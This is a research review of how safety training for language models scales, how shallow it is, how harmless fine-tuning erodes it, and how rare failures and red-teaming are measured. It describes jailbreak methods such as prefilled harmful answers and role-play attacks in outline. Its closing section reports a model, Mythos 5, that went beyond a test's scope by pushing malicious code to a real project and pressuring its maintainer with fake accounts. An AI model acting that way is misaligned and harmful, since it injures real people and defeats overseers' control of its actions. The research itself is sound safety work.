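Imitating ordinary people has proved harder, though the main evidence comes from prompting, not fine-tuning. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 people, along with a summary of what to write next. Software trained to recognize authorship then compared the imitations with each person's own text on the same subject. It classified the two as the work of one author about 95 to 97 percent of the time for news articles and emails, 50 to 66 percent for forum posts and only 17 to 21 percent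 for blogs.

The high scores for news and email partly reflect subject matter and genre. Even without any samples, the models Wang and colleagues tested this way scored about 93 percent on news and 85 percent on email. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Wang and colleagues used no human raters, so their results don't show whether a friend or colleague would find the imitations convincing.

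The two studies are compatible because trained writers also disliked the prompted imitations of famous authors. Their opinion changed when the models were fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues chose not to fine-tune because most people have too little writing to train on. In their email collection, the set they sampled from averaged only about 26 emails per person, whereas each author model was trained on an author's complete published works.

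## How much safety training data is enough, and how deep the training goes

Developers usually test a model trained to refuse harmful requests by sending it some and measuring what proportion it helps with. Researchers call this proportion the attack success rate. A low rate on one set of prompts is reassuring only if those prompts resemble what the model will face in use.

When a model fails a safety test too often, it may have had too little training, or its training examples may not have covered the behavior being tested. A model that has seen only blunt requests followed by immediate refusals has not been trained to stop halfway through a harmful answer, and ten times as many of those examples may not teach it to.

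### Attack success from 100 to 63,094 pairs

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) plots learning curves for four safety methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. The model complied with only 6 percent of plain harmful requests, so it already looked trained before the experiment began. The researchers therefore used a harder test of about 313 harmful requests accompanied by wording that discourages refusals. The original model complied with 35 percent of these.

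Each training example was a pair of responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the model's parameters to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The other three methods leave the parameters unchanged and shift the model's internal activity as it generates text. Contrastive activation addition adds the average difference in activity between safe and unsafe responses. Probe-based steering adds a direction learned by a small classifier. Flow-based steering trains a small separate network to move unsafe activity toward safe activity.

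The table shows attack success for DPO and flow-based steering. "Filtered" pairs are the 5,406 in which one response was safe and the other unsafe.

| Training pairs | DPO, all pairs | DPO, filtered pairs | Flow, all pairs | Flow, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 30.1% | 26.9% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
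| 10,000 | 19.8% | – | 35.6% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – | 32.4% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – | 36.5% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – | 35.3% | – |

With all the pairs, DPO barely changed the model at first and then kept improving it until the data ran out. On logarithmic axes the curve gets steeper, with an exponent of about 0.04 between 100 and 1,000 pairs, 0.20 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 0.38 after that. Lin, Huang and colleagues' scaling law predicts a flat start like this one, which lasted until about 500 pairs, when attack success was still 33 percent.

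Among the other methods, contrastive activation addition and probe-based steering stayed between 34 and 35 percent at every dataset size, which is where the model started. Their curves were flat because the methods had no visible effect, not because they had saturated. Flow-based steering's results fluctuated with unfiltered pairs. With filtered pairs, it reached 27 percent after only 200 pairs and then hardly improved.

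Guan and colleagues warn that the models trained on larger sets also took more training steps. Every DPO model made two passes through its data, with 256 pairs per update, so the model with 100 pairs received about two updates and the model with 63,094 received nearly 500. The flat start may only mean that the smallest runs had too few updates to change the model much. More passes over the same 100 pairs might have achieved much more, as repetition did for Ren and colleagues' mathematics model.

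The number of steps can't explain the difference between the two DPO columns, though. At about 5,000 pairs, both models had received roughly 40 updates, but the model trained on unfiltered data complied with 25 percent of the requests and the one trained on filtered data complied with only one of about 313. (With so few prompts, the second model's true rate could still be nearly 2 percent.) Using more than twelve times as much unfiltered data didn't make up the difference. A smaller comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same result, with 12.5 percent attack success after training on all 63,094 pairs and none after training on the filtered 5,406.

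### When a few hundred examples go a long way

Other experiments suggest that a small number of safety examples can be enough, at least to preserve refusals while a model learns something else. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples mixed with a few safety examples. Without any safety examples, attacks succeeded about 58 percent of the time.

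| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 51% | 39% | 27% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Refusals spread across types of harm | 47% | 31% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples, and doubling the set from 500 to 1,000 removed only one or two more points. Careful selection helped most when examples were scarce. By 1,000, the difference between the two rows was within the noise.

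In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from selecting the safety examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for seven practical tasks, adding 1 percent safety examples to each dataset. Attack success averaged 59.2 percent with randomly chosen examples and 13.7 percent with examples chosen by their method. The method picks the harmful requests for which the model's internal activity differs most between reading its own answer and reading a reference refusal.

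A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why this might work. Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered led to lower attack success in all three models tested. The responses were identical, so the benefit must have come from the choice of requests.

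If a developer adds examples at random and the model already handles most of them, the learning curve will flatten even though a few well-chosen examples could still help, so a flat curve does not by itself establish saturation. Both studies also measure how much data it takes to preserve a behavior during other training, which may be far less than it takes to teach the behavior.

### A model that refuses everything

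Attack success rate alone can't show when safety training has saturated, because it keeps falling as a model becomes more reluctant in general, even if the model isn't getting better at recognizing harm. A program that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero. Developers also need to plot over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

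As Pham and colleagues added safety examples, over-refusal rose noticeably while the gains in safety shrank. Guan and colleagues trained three models with DPO on the same 5,406 filtered pairs, and their results show how much this trade-off depends on the model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 69.2% |
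| Llama, 8 billion | 29.7% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 21.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The Llama model stopped complying with the attack and became, if anything, slightly more willing to answer harmless prompts, so it had apparently learned to tell the two apart. The smallest Qwen model resisted the attack almost as well, but it refused more than two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The data-scaling curves above come from this model, so some of its steep improvement with filtered pairs probably came from a general reluctance to answer. The curves plot only attack success, so they don't show when the model began refusing more harmless prompts.

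Suppose the small Qwen model receives 100 harmful requests worded like those in the test and 1,000 harmless ones that look dangerous. The training would prevent about 35 harmful answers and cause about 216 more refusals of harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the 35 answers would have been. We can reasonably say that safety training has saturated only when more data can't lower either the rate of harmful answers or the rate of refusing harmless requests without raising the other.

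### How far into a response the training reaches

Even a model that does well on both curves may have learned less than it seems. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response, a finding known as shallow safety alignment. This finding is more specific than the superficial alignment hypothesis because it concerns where in a response the change occurs.

To measure this, researchers compare the base model with the safety-trained one position by position, much as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues did with ordinary prompts. They give both models a harmful request and the response up to that point, and record the probability each assigns to every possible next token. At each position *t* they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

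KL(*t*) = Σ p_trained(*v*) × log [p_trained(*v*) / p_base(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If training had changed the model's behavior throughout the response, the divergence would stay high from beginning to end.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues reported that the safety-trained model differed from the base model mostly in the first few tokens of a response and was close to it after that. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). The divergence between the trained and base models fell from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 later on.

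A simplified case helps in interpreting these numbers. Suppose only two next words are possible, one that refuses and one that complies, and the base model gives the refusing word a 10 percent probability. A divergence of 1.8 would mean that training had raised this to about 90 percent, and 0.5 would mean about 50 percent. Real differences are spread over thousands of tokens, many of them punctuation. Even so, training has clearly changed the later positions much less than the early ones, though it has still changed them somewhat.

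In ordinary use a shallow change is enough, because once a response has begun with an apology, even a base model will tend to continue it as a refusal. The change protects less well when the response begins some other way. When Bach and colleagues supplied a harmful beginning, the Llama 3.1 model continued with harmful content 90 percent of the time, two Qwen models 86 and 96 percent, and the older Llama 2 chat model 23 percent. Guan and colleagues had found that the same Llama 3.1 model complied with only 2 percent of plain harmful requests.

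Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which the response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Bach and colleagues tested this on the Llama 2 chat model. The added examples reduced attack success from 23 to 0.8 percent when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, and from an average of 51 to 1.6 percent against an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals. The model also kept more of its safety behavior after later fine-tuning on harmless data, when a measure of harmful answers was 4.4 percent, compared with 21.4 percent without the added examples.

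### Why the later words change less

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to incomplete learning. They argue that parameters affecting the first words of a response receive corrections from many parts of the response, because those words influence every later prediction. Parameters that matter only for later words receive weaker corrections, and training ends before it has finished changing them.

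As a sign of incomplete learning, Bach and colleagues count the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. The count was higher when the response so far was harmful than when it was harmless, with about 45 against 30 near the start and 35 against 25 later. This is weak evidence, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the base model must give some tokens a higher probability whenever the two models differ at all. The count also falls at later positions, where the theory says that more of the base model's habits should remain. Bach and colleagues suggest that the early tokens reflect a conflict between old and new preferences during training.

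Their intervention is more persuasive. As the Llama 3.1 model wrote, they lowered the scores of these tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favored them. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply only the first four tokens of a harmful answer from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and changed scores on most tests of general ability by no more than a point or two. So the difference between the two models already contains enough information to steer later parts of the response. But exaggerating this difference would also help if other explanations of shallow alignment were correct.

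Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue in the direction the text is already going. After the words "I'm sorry, but I", a base model can already guess much of the rest of a refusal, so the training example has little left to teach it. The mathematics is simple for supervised fine-tuning. If the model gives the correct next token probability *p*, the loss pushes up that token's score with a force of

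1 − *p*.

A surprising first word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a predictable later word with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01.

From this, Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves later positions close to the base model if the base model is nearly certain of each later word. But in the base models they measured, the average probability for the next word rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The researchers describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. That seems fair, but the softer version predicts only that later words change less, not that they hardly change.

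The two explanations imply different effects from adding more data. If later positions only receive a weak signal, enough ordinary refusals might eventually train those positions too. On Lyu and colleagues' account, they would help much less, because ordinary refusals contain no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model again for a particular purpose, using harmless data. Bach and colleagues found that training three models on ordinary instructions raised their measure of harmful answers from 0–1.4 percent to 21–26 percent.

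Guan and colleagues found larger safety losses with harder tests. After DPO, their three models complied with a role-playing attack 2.7 percent of the time on average, and further training on 20,000 harmless examples raised this to 43.6 percent. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 0.4 to 3.6 percent, so a developer who repeated just that test would have missed most of the damage. The results also varied widely between models. Under the role-playing attack, the Llama model's compliance rose from zero to 2.9 percent, while the larger Qwen model's rose from 6.7 to 86.9 percent.

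Some of the caution the models lost was excessive. Average over-refusal fell from 27.7 to 17.5 percent, and for the smallest model it fell by more than half. As one remedy, Guan and colleagues left the weakened model unchanged and added a separate probe that blocks answers when the model's internal activity looks unsafe. This reduced average attack success for the larger Qwen model from 50 to 4.2 percent, with little additional over-refusal.

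Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can undo much of a model's safety training. They first gave Llama and Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters extra safety training until the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After the fine-tuning, the models complied with 60 to 86 percent of those requests.

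These conditions were harsh enough that one Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 66 to 52 percent, and then to 31 percent after 5,000 harmless examples, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gentler training, in which Guo and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, delayed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it. Training on 100 examples raised attack success to between 11 and 25 percent in the Llama models and to no more than 2.5 percent in the Qwen models, but 5,000 examples raised it to between 17 and 59 percent. Developers also have a reason to train less gently, since Zhang and colleagues found that larger parameter updates generally improved performance on the new task, though they did more harm to safety.

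Guo and colleagues argue that the models still recognized harmful requests but no longer converted that recognition into a refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying words grew faster. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero, which suggests that much of the old behavior was still there. But attack success was also zero just before the models collapsed, so returning to zero doesn't show that the repaired models would be any more durable.

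They also report that copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where in the model the change arose. The model computes its next word almost directly from that activity, so copying it would undo nearly any change from fine-tuning, whichever layer the change began in.

A second argument, from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is that harmless training can affect safety because the path of training curves toward the directions of parameter change that safety depends on. The initial push from an unrelated task may well miss these directions, since a model has billions of parameters and safety may depend on only a few directions of change.

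In a simplified version with one sensitive direction, training for a time *t* moves the parameters a distance *x* along it, where

*x* = ½γ*t*² and safety loss = ½λ*x*² = ⅛λγ²*t*⁴.

Here γ measures how strongly the path curves, and λ measures how sensitive safety is to movement in that direction. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure. The result applies only to early training and assumes the model starts with perfect safety behavior. "Safety loss" here means a drop in the probability of ideal responses, which may not correspond to how often attacks succeed.

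Guo and colleagues' measurements also indicate that safety depends on relatively few directions. Safety training had made the Llama model about a hundred times less sensitive to small parameter changes across most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then increased the sensitivity elevenfold in part of the last layer. The most fragile spot may therefore develop during this fine-tuning, whereas in Springer and colleagues' theory it is there from the start.

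### Why passing every test doesn't guarantee durability

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers can't measure the durability of safety training by testing only a finished model's inputs and outputs, however thorough the tests. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond completely differently to the same update.

Two models can behave identically and still respond very differently to the same training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two parameters. Whether these are 2 and 3 or 200 and 0.03, the model multiplies every input by 6, so the two versions always give the same output. A small training step that raises the output changes it in proportion to the sum of the squared parameters, which is 13 for the first version and about 40,000 for the second. The same step therefore moves the second version's output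 about 3,000 times as far.

Bakman and colleagues extend this idea to larger networks and show that a single update on harmless data can make a model give a forbidden answer when it had never given one before. They also built language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, then failed all three after one update on ordinary instructions.

The models in that experiment were deliberately trained to be fragile, so it does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a model will stay safe after fine-tuning, but there can still be evidence that it will. If a developer fine-tunes ten similar models on typical customer data and they all stay safe, that is some reason to expect the same of an eleventh. That evidence comes from testing models after an update, as Bakman and colleagues recommend, and asking the original model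 more questions cannot replace it.

### More data or different data?

The clearest evidence that the kind of data matters comes from Lyu and colleagues. They trained the Llama 2 chat model in three ways, using a published set of 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested it by placing 50 tokens of harmful text either at the start of its response or partway through a refusal.

| What the training examples contained | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text partway through |
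|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| A harmful beginning, then a refusal | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Harmful text partway through a refusal, then a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Models trained on the same requests and refusals behaved very differently depending on what they were trained to recover from. Each kind of training worked best against the test it most resembled. With Qi and colleagues' remedy, shown in the middle row, the model still complied more than a fifth of the time when the harmful text came later.

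The model in the top row may still have been undertrained, and 100,000 plain refusals might also have brought 80 percent down to 10. Ruling that out would require results on these same tests from models trained on different numbers of plain refusals, but Lyu and colleagues used only one amount.

Guo and colleagues come closer to varying the amount of safety data. They gave one copy of each model 256 safety examples and another 10,000, and both copies then scored zero on the standard test. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from two collections, A and B.

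| Model and harmless collection | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, A | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, B | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, A | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, B | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The larger set always gave more protection than the smaller one, by 5 to 26 points, though the test before fine-tuning had shown no sign of this difference. But every model failed most of the time, and in one case the model with 10,000 extra examples did slightly worse than the model with none.

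Another result suggests that the larger set had a more lasting effect on the Llama model. When Guo and colleagues started the fine-tuned models' responses with an apology, attack success fell to 2 percent for the copy trained on 10,000 examples but only to 35 percent for the copy trained on 256. The first copy could still continue a refusal and had mainly become less likely to start one.

The two sets differed in kind as well as size. The 10,000 examples were plain refusals. Guo and colleagues describe the 256 as "safety augmentation samples", and Bach and colleagues use almost the same term for Qi and colleagues' remedy. The copy trained on 10,000 examples also received about forty times as many updates. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of quantity, content and training time on depth.

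In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of data much earlier, in pretraining. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful requests asked which drug would cause a given injury. All their small models learned to refuse these requests when asked directly. One model's pretraining data left out every statement that answered such a request. They gave another model the same data with a short safety judgment inserted at regular intervals, and also added these judgments to its fine-tuning examples.

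When Li and colleagues supplied the start of the response, the model without the judgments gave harmful answers 30.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for the model with them. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2 percent without the judgments and 2.2 percent with them. The two models answered safe questions about equally well. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the safer model had been trained to judge text that was already written, but here it had also processed extra text.

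Only Guan and colleagues, in their DPO experiments, varied the amount and the kind of data separately, and both mattered. Going from 1,000 pairs to about 5,000 reduced attack success by 6 points with unfiltered data and by 24 points with filtered data. The model was undertrained, and many of its training pairs did not contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. However, they tested the model with reworded requests and did not put harmful text into its response. Existing experiments on depth show that different data helps, but they don't show how much adding more of the same data would have helped.

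## Testing for rare failures: sample sizes and red-teaming

The safety tests described so far used a few hundred prompts each, and an informal demonstration may use ten. Tests this small will usually expose a model that fails often, but they are nearly useless for measuring a failure rate of one in a thousand answers.

### What a run of good answers shows

If a model fails on a fraction f of prompts and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. A model that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of passing ten trials in a row.

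The same formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test. By convention this is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is good once n reaches 30 or so.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
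|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Seeing one failure doesn't narrow down the failure rate much either. If a visitor gets one bad answer in ten tries, the rate is probably between 0.3 and 45 percent.

Comparing two models takes far more trials. To tell a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, a tester needs roughly

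n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 4,700

trials per model. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. With 300 trials each, the tester would expect about three failures from one model and one or two from the other, which could easily be chance. Over a million requests, the same models would fail about 10,000 and 5,000 times.

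When both failure rates are ten times lower, telling them apart takes about ten times as many trials, so very low failure rates are hard to measure as well as to reach. A developer who doubles the safety data and sees no change on 300 prompts may still have halved the failure rate.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that compares two secret codes in constant time. An ordinary equality test can leak information through how long it takes, so they counted its use as a failure. In 2,000 attempts per model, they typically saw no failures before or after fine-tuning, which wasn't enough to estimate the failure rates or tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to confirm that it had.

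### Random failure and partial understanding

According to the 2021 comment, a half-trained model fails at random across a task, instead of learning some parts and not others. An average failure rate can't test this. For example, model A could fail on any prompt 10 percent of the time, while model B always fails on 10 percent of topics and never on the rest. If a tester picks topics at random and tries each one once, both models fail 10 percent of the time on average, and their scores vary by the same amount from one test to the next.

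Repeating the same prompts separates them.

| | Model A: random failure | Model B: partial understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a failed prompt fails again | 10% | 100% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in ten tries | 65% | 10% |
| Prompts that fail all ten tries | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

In general, if the probability of failure varies from prompt to prompt with mean f and variance V, then

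chance that a random prompt fails twice = f² + V.

For model A this is 0.01, and for model B it is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A tester can save effort by repeating only the prompts that failed. If one of them fails five more times in a row, model A is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen under model A once in 100,000 cases. Model B needs training examples about its missing topics, while more data of the same kind might help model A.

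Repetition can also create false confidence. For N prompts tried m times each, the effective number of independent trials is about

N × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ = V ÷ [f(1 − f)].

Here ρ is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Ten tries at each of 300 prompts therefore count as 3,000 independent trials for model A but only 300 for model B. A developer who sees no failures in those 3,000 answers and doesn't know which kind of model produced them can safely claim only the 1 percent bound.

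Repeating the exact same prompt can also mislead testers. If the randomness in its output were turned off, model A would give the same answer every time and look like model B. A model that fails on one wording of a question would seem to know nothing about the topic. Testers therefore need to reword prompts as well as repeat them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They recorded one answer to each request with the model always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness.

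| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama resembles neither imaginary model. It gave a harmful answer at least once to about three-quarters of the requests, which supports the comment's picture of failures scattered across the task. But the probability of failure varied enormously between requests. A few drew a harmful answer straight away, while about a quarter drew none in 10,000 tries, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate for each of those is 0.03 percent.

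An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer, even for a perfect model. The Olmo result is somewhat reassuring because it implies that, if the judge made false alarms equally often for every model, they could account for at most 17.9 percent of requests, far below the Llama figures. But the judge could be worse at reading one model's refusals than another's.

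The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. Ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, also sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Red-teaming is a search

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model fail. Finding one is enough to refute a claim that the model never fails in that way, and it gives the developer an example to train on. Red-teaming doesn't measure the failure rate, because red-teamers choose prompts they think are likely to cause a failure and often keep going until one does.

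The outcome of red-teaming depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of finding a failure, and a team that makes 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. The first team could report no problems while the second reports a successful attack on the same model.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a red-teaming search that finds no failures either, because it requires a random sample from a stated set of prompts, and a red-teamer's attempts tend to resemble one another. Two thousand failed attempts that all wrap a request in a story provide almost no evidence about requests in Portuguese. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or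 stopping at a poor solution.

To estimate how often a successful attack will cause failures in real use, a tester needs to know how often the attack works and how often users would send it. An attack that works half the time but appears in one request per 100,000 adds about five failures per million requests. Testers can measure how often the attack works by repeating and rewording the prompt. They need data on real use to estimate how often users send it, and that frequency can change quickly if someone posts the attack online.

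### Estimating rates too small to count

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for enough failures to occur. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x).

Here k is the number of answers sampled, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and unsafe versions, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would most likely have found no failures in that many answers.

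Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the fine-tuning. For each possible next token u, they calculate

log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α × [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and larger values push the model further away from what it learned. With α at 4.5, the code-writing model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. The researchers then assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line as α falls, and follow the line back to the fine-tuned model.

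Straight-line extrapolation over such a distance is risky, and they concede that part of its success in this example was luck. Still, 37 of the 41 test estimates came within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. For fine-tuned versions of the Qwen model, about 1,000 labeled attempts were enough to estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. The method needs the model's full token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, so an outside tester who can only send prompts to a finished model can't use it.

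These methods estimate how often a model fails on prompts the tester already has. Jones and colleagues address the larger set of prompts that it will meet after release. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions a day. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then forecast the highest such probability among n queries from the pattern

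−log p_max(n) = C × n^(−k),

with C and k fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives 10^−1.8, or about 1.7 percent, for the worst query in 100,000. The tester may have seen only safe answers and can still predict trouble.

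They tested this on Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. To reduce computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked for a telltale keyword, and the forecasts were also accurate.

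The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. People who adapt their attacks to the model would break that assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages and estimates how often a model reaches each level of severity once it has reached the one before. If each of five stages has a probability of one in ten, the event's rate is 1 in 100,000, yet a tester can measure every stage with a modest sample. The paper's estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

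Such an estimate is also hard to evaluate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.001 percentage points, but its error on a logarithmic scale is infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite in this case and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

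### Small changes in training, large changes in safety scores

A large test can measure one fine-tuned model precisely and still be a poor guide to the training method. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, a Llama and a Mistral, on two collections of harmless instructions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance events in training such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

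In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. Some of that difference came from randomness in the answers, since scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single model five times. In one of their examples, the same model receives the same request for insults about Asian students twice, and it scolds the user in one answer and writes xenophobic abuse in the other.

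These were small models with very high failure rates, so the nine-point spread may not carry over to a carefully trained commercial system. Even so, a developer who wants to know which of two datasets is better has to train several models on each. Training one model per dataset and running 4,700 trials on each model shows only which model is safer. Similarly, a change of a few points in a learning curve between 1,000 and 2,000 examples may come from the seed.

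### Right answers and harmful actions

More trials don't help if they test the wrong behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 during a hacking exercise that required Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

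In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described the institute's replay of the incident with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model just before the attack, with a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the situation.

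With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (counting preparing for an attack as well as carrying one out). When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Twenty-five out of 25 implies a true rate of at least 89 percent in that situation, so this was not a rare random lapse. A developer could have asked Mythos 5 a million questions about whether such attacks were acceptable, received good answers, and learned little about what it would do partway through a long task.

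Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

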